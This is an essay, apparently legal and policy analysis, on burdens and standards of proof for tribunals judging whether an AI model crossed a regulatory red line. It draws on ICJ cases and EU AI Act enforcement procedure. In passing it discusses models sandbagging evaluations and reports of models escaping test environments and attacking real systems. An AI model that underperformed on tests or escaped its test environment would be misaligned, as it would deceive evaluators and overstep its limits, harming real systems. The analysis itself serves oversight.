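A tribunal draws an adverse inference when it concludes something against a party because of how that party handled the evidence. Before drawing one over sandbagging, it should first want proof that the same version of the model reliably does better under other conditions, in fresh runs. It should then want checks that rule out refusals, faulty tools and botched safety training as causes of the low scores. Finally, it should want evidence that the developer arranged the low scores or knew of them and kept quiet, such as an instruction to the model, training data that rewarded failure, or an internal message. If the developer played no part, the tribunal should disregard the misleading tests without holding them against the developer.

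Proof that the model does better in other settings will often establish that it has the ability in question, so the tribunal won't need to infer it. Inference matters more for other abilities. For example, a company that rigged its hacking tests should not expect anyone to trust its clean results on biological weapons.

Evidence about the developer's role would have to come mostly from its own records. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November to let four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards. Apollo Research will have access to selected versions of models saved during training, relevant training data, and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. Such records could expose an arrangement to lower scores, or help an innocent developer show that there was none.

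The scheme has limits that would matter in a dispute. thezvi objects that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It may, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

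If a red-line treaty or statute required this kind of access, a developer's refusal could itself justify an adverse inference. As with missing logs, a refusal is much weaker evidence without such a duty, since honest companies may also refuse in order to protect trade secrets.

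## Who must prove what, and how strong must the proof be?

A tribunal may remain unsure whether a model crossed a red line even with a full log, fresh test runs and access to the developer's records, but it still has to decide the case. The burden of proof determines which party loses if the evidence leaves the matter undecided. The standard of proof is how convinced the tribunal must be before it finds a breach.

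Suppose the tribunal in the invented case believes there is a 60% chance that the model crossed the line. If the inspectors must prove a breach to a standard of 90%, they lose. If the developer must prove to the same standard that its model did not cross the line, the developer loses, because the chance of a breach would have to be below 10%. At this standard, the side with the burden of proof loses whenever the tribunal puts the chance of a breach between 10% and 90%. Many disputes about AI tests could fall in that range. In the earlier calculation about sandbagging, for example, a failed test left a 41% chance that the model had the forbidden ability.

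### The costs of the two mistakes

A tribunal makes a false alarm if it acts against a model that did not cross the red line, and a miss if it does not act against one that did. Let C_fa be the loss from a false alarm, C_miss the loss from a miss, and p the probability, given all the evidence, that the model crossed the line.

If the tribunal acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_fa. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when

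p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_fa

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss)

| Relative costs | Act when the chance of a breach exceeds |
|---|---|
| A miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm | 1% |
| A miss costs 9 times as much | 10% |
| The costs are equal | 50% |
| A false alarm costs 9 times as much as a miss | 90% |
| A false alarm costs 99 times as much | 99% |

If a mistaken ruling is equally bad for either side, a claim should succeed when it is more likely true than not, which is the usual standard in English and American civil cases. Criminal courts require much stronger proof, and one common justification is that convicting an innocent person is far worse than acquitting a guilty one.

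The threshold depends on the measure the tribunal is considering. If taking the model off the market for a month would cost an innocent developer and its customers €10 million, and leaving a dangerous model on sale for that month would cause €90 million of harm on average, the threshold for a one-month restriction is 10%. A fine and a public condemnation might cost an innocent developer €90 million, while failing to punish a guilty one might cost only €10 million, mostly in lost deterrence, because the restriction already keeps the model away from attackers. The threshold for the punishment is then 90%. A tribunal that is 60% sure should therefore restrict the model but not punish the developer.

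The cost of a miss should include only harm that the tribunal could have prevented by acting. If the developer has published the model's weights, an order to stop distributing them won't recover the copies that people already have. If the order would prevent €5 million of harm instead of €90 million, the threshold rises to 67%, and a 60% belief is no longer enough.

The rule gives strange results when the possible harm is enormous. If a miss does a million times as much harm as a false alarm, the rule justifies acting on a one-in-a-million chance of a breach, a threshold that almost any accusation would clear. Accusers would have a reason to describe every harm as catastrophic. A defender of the rule could answer that the calculation leaves out some harms of false alarms, such as the loss of many useful models, but nobody can measure those harms well. It seems wiser for legislators to fix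 a threshold for each type of measure in advance and use the rule to check that the thresholds are sensible.

Another objection is moral, because the rule treats punishing the innocent as just one more harm to weigh against others. Someone who believes that an innocent company has a right not to be punished will want a high standard of proof for fines, even when the rule recommends a lower one. The rule is therefore easier to defend for precautions than for punishments.

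### Why developers might have to prove safety

Several advocates of red lines want developers to carry the burden of proof. According to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, the burden shifts to developers once policymakers have defined a line well enough, and a developer that can't prove compliance must redesign its system. The post compares this with nuclear power, where an operator must prove that the probability of failure is extraordinarily low before running a plant, even if it doesn't yet know how to build one that safe. The post also argues that later fines and liability cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control.

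The post concedes that developers of many current language models probably could not meet this burden. The models are too opaque for confident predictions, and a successful analysis would probably show that they do cross the lines. The post argues that this does not justify relaxing the requirement, because the level of safety should depend on what people need protection from, not on what developers can achieve.

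Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe what a developer would have to prove. They want developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their safety tests, and outside experts to review the justifications. For an existing model, the main assumptions are:

- The testers have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the proxy task would also fail the real one.
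- The testers elicited the model's abilities adequately.

Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions for forecasts about future models, including that forecasters are tracking everything that makes models more capable. They suggest that regulation could stop development if tests reveal too much danger, or if the developer's justifications are missing or inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold with "very high probability".

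They think a developer may be able to justify these assumptions for human misuse, but they see no clear way to justify all of them for harm an AI system might cause on its own, partly because the system might notice a method no human has thought of. If the developer bore this burden in the invented case, even 10,000 failures would not be enough to meet it.

There are good reasons to put the burden of proving safety on developers before release. They have the model and the training data, they are best placed to fix problems, and they profit from the release. The burden is harder to justify in a dispute over whether a particular model crossed a red line. If no developer can currently prove compliance, every developer would lose such a dispute, and a breach finding would no longer distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. A model might not have crossed the line even though its developer failed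 to show that it was safe.

### Why accusers might have to prove a breach

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million for a breach (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A mistaken finding may also permanently damage a company's reputation, even if a court later cancels the fine.

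Proving that something did not happen is also much harder than proving that it did, so a developer with a safe model could lose for lack of proof.

If an accusation were enough to make a developer prove its innocence, a government could use one to burden a foreign competitor or get a look at its model. Even well-founded accusations will attract suspicion of political motives. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that planned EU investigations could increase tensions with the United States, whose president, Donald Trump, has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Requiring the accuser to first produce a result that others can check would make it harder to bring a purely political case, and harder for a losing state to dismiss the finding as political.

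The two positions are compatible if they apply to different decisions. A regulator can refuse permission to release a model until the developer justifies its safety claims, while anyone who accuses the developer of a breach has to prove it. A developer that is refused permission loses time and money, but nobody has declared that it broke a fundamental rule.

### What the International Court of Justice requires

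The International Court of Justice (ICJ) settles legal disputes between states. It has never ruled on an AI red line, so its cases are analogies. But it has had to decide cases where the accusations were very serious and the accused state controlled much of the evidence.

In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice considered the explosions that damaged two British destroyers in Albanian waters on 22 October 1946. Britain counted 44 dead and 42 injured. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found 22 moored mines in the same channel. Britain suggested that Albania had laid them but offered almost no evidence, and Albania replied that it had no navy.

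Britain focused on the allegation that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Its main witness, a former Yugoslav naval officer, said he had seen mines being loaded onto two ships in a Yugoslav port and that the ships left a few days before the explosions. The judges did not decide whether he was telling the truth. Even if he was, he had not seen the ships lay mines in Albanian waters. The judges held that a charge of "such exceptional gravity" required more certainty than Britain had provided.

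Britain also argued that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. The Court held that Albania's control of its waters neither proved that it knew nor shifted the burden of proof. But Albania could not simply plead ignorance, and might have to explain what it had done to find out. Because a victim often can't get direct proof of events inside another state's territory, the Court allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt".

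The evidence met that test. Albania had been watching the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers there in May. After the British sweep, it protested about the minesweepers but not about the mines, and it opened no inquiry. Laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, and the nearest was about 500 metres from the shore. The Court also sent naval experts to test what Albanian lookouts could have noticed. On a moonless night, from a lookout post, they could hear a small motor ship with no lights at 1,800 metres and see it at more than 500. The Court concluded that Albania must have known, and held it responsible.

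AI developers have similar control over their models and usage records. An inspector with access only to the public product can't read the developer's internal alerts. If the developer's monitors record every session and would have flagged the prohibited attack, a tribunal might infer that the developer knew about it, much as the ICJ inferred knowledge from the lookout posts. The accuser would still have to establish facts that support the inference, and couldn't just claim that the company must have known.

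In the Bosnian Genocide case, which Bosnia and Herzegovina brought against Serbia and Montenegro, the International Court of Justice (2007) again applied a standard of proof "appropriate to charges of exceptional gravity". It required fully conclusive evidence for genocide itself and a high level of certainty for a failure to prevent genocide. The Court also held that a state's responsibility under the Genocide Convention is not criminal. A tribunal can therefore raise the standard of proof for a grave accusation without treating the case as a criminal trial.

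Serbia and Montenegro argued that the Court could not find a state responsible for genocide until a criminal court had convicted an individual. The judges rejected this, partly because the leaders who committed the crime might still control the police, prosecutors and courts, making a conviction impossible. A developer could make a similar argument to a red-line tribunal by insisting on proof from its own internal records and then refusing to release them. The tribunal could set a high standard of proof and still let the accuser choose how to meet it.

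### How the European Commission would handle a case

The European Union already has a procedure for testing models and penalising developers. Its AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. To find a breach, the Commission therefore has to show that a provider failed to do this work, which may be much easier than proving that a model has a particular forbidden ability.

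The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission can evaluate an AI model. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand access to the model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, including every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing, and the provider can object if it doubts their independence.

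The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the tests. This stops the provider from watching the evaluation and preparing for it. But it also removes the provider's own record of the attempts, which could have revealed failed attempts that the testers left out, so the provider has to rely on what the Commission discloses.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and consider the reply. The provider gets at least 21 days to reply, up from 14 in the draft that Bertuzzi (2026) described in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. The reply can be up to 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence. If the Commission had made the 10,000 attempts in the invented case, the provider's experts would need to read about 476 transcripts a day to finish within 21 days, although the provider can ask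 for more time.

The provider can't see the file until it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document that the findings mention, with confidential parts blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the other documents on the file without redactions, as long as they don't share those documents with the provider. This arrangement would suit an attempt log with dangerous contents. But the right of access excludes the Commission's internal documents, and the regulation does not specify whether these include raw test logs. If they do, the provider might see the three successes but not the 9,997 failures.

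The regulation has no numerical standard of proof, but it allows the Commission to act early on weaker evidence. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on a "prima facie finding" of a breach, which is one that looks justified at first sight, before the provider has given its full answer. The cost rule also supports accepting weaker evidence for an urgent restriction than for a later fine. But the regulation sets no maximum length for the restriction, and a long one can cost an innocent provider as much as a fine.

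As of early December 2026, the Commission had not completed a case, and public reporting showed no decision that any provider of a general-purpose model had broken the Act. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models got out of test environments and attacked real systems. KultureGeek reported that it received the replies on 24 November. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, but the Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information".

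The companies may dispute whether the Act applies to tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quoted a Commission official as saying the Commission will not enforce the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some legal experts believe the Act covers only models already on the market.

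The Act's outright bans are closer to red lines. Since 2 December, one of them has covered AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. An authority could soon have to decide whether one forbidden picture, which testers got after thousands of prompts, is enough to bring an ordinary image generator under this ban. The Commission's guidelines on how the ban applies are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January.

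### A proposal for a staged procedure

The procedure proposed below combines the cost rule with the ICJ's approach to evidence that the accused controls. The percentages are illustrative.

The accuser starts by filing a result confirmed in fresh runs, along with the attempt log. It also states which rule the model broke and whether it is making a capability, conduct or safeguard claim. The developer then has to preserve the accused version and answer within a fixed time. Since it holds the model and the usage data, a bare denial is not enough, and it has to address the reported result with records or tests of its own. It does not have to prove that the model could never cross the line. The burden of proving a breach stays with the accuser throughout, but the standard rises with the consequence:

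| Consequence | Chance of a breach required | Relative costs this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Order to preserve the model and produce records | 5% | A miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm |
| Restriction for up to 30 days | 10% | A miss costs 9 times as much |
| Breach finding, with an order to repair the model | 75% | A false alarm costs 3 times as much as a miss |
| Fine or permanent ban | 90% | A false alarm costs 9 times as much |

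In the invented example, experience with similar models suggests a 2% chance that this one has the forbidden ability, or odds of 1 to 49. Grading errors alone could have produced the inspectors' three unchecked successes, so those successes barely change the odds, and the inspectors can't yet open a case.

They then rerun the three prompts successfully. If there is a 1% chance that a prompt misleads the grader every time, the successful reruns multiply the odds of a breach by at most about 100. The chance of a breach rises to 67%, which is enough for the 30-day restriction but not for a breach finding.

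Next, a neutral expert checks the server logs and confirms that the attack changed the intended files. If an incapable model would have produced all this evidence only once in 1,000 cases, the multiplier is at most 1,000 and the chance rises to about 95%. A tribunal could then impose a fine under a rule that the model "must not be able to" carry out the attack. If the starting chance had been 0.5% instead of 2%, the same evidence would have raised it to 83%, enough for an order to repair the model but not for a fine. The starting figure therefore needs an explanation, and the parties should be able to challenge it.

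The developer might answer that the simulated network was too easy to break into. If the developer shows that the inspectors left a password in plain view, the chance of a breach could fall below 10%, in which case the restriction should end. The assumptions Barnett and Thiergart want developers to declare would be useful here, because a developer that relied on a similar simulation to argue that its model was safe can't easily dismiss this one when the model succeeds in it.

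The same result would give much less support to the other claims. If the rule forbids attacks in ordinary use, the tribunal could order a random sample of the developer's records. A developer that refused could not then argue that attacks are rare, but the inspectors would still need evidence that attacks occur in ordinary use. If the rule concerns safeguards and the inspectors had switched them off, they would have no confirmed result for that claim and would need to run a new test.

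#### Objections from the inspectors

Results on a simulated network can be confirmed quickly, which partly answers the complaint inspectors may make that confirmation takes too long when a dangerous model is on sale. If the inspectors can run 50 copies at once and each run takes an hour, 20 new runs of each of the three prompts take about two hours. But checking a recipe for a biological weapon could take months and would itself be dangerous. In such cases, the tribunal should be able to order a short restriction based on the opinion of an independent expert who has read the transcript, just as the Commission can order one based on a prima facie finding.

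The 90% threshold applies to punishment and permanent bans. It may seem far too high for a model that could help somebody kill thousands of people, but the restriction protects the public in the meantime, and legislators could set the restriction's threshold below 10% for the worst harms.

#### Objections from the developer

The developer has a strong objection to the low threshold for restrictions. If a tribunal's estimates are accurate and it restricts every model with a 10% chance of a breach, nine out of ten restricted models will not have crossed the red line. Renewing a restriction every month would also amount to a permanent ban, imposed with one-ninth of the confidence that a ban is supposed to require.

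The tribunal can reduce this problem by raising the threshold at each renewal. If customers begin to leave for good, the second month might cost an innocent developer €60 million instead of €10 million. With €90 million of harm still at stake, the threshold rises to 40%. Public compensation for developers that turn out to be innocent would also make restrictions fairer and give governments a reason not to request them lightly.

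A developer in one country may distrust inspectors from a rival country, even with a log. A neutral expert should therefore repeat the confirmation run on the preserved model before the tribunal orders anything beyond a short restriction. This works only if the developer's government lets the expert in. If it refuses, the tribunal can rely on circumstantial evidence, as the ICJ has done. But the tribunal should not find a breach on the refusal alone, because a government may refuse just to protect military or commercial secrets.
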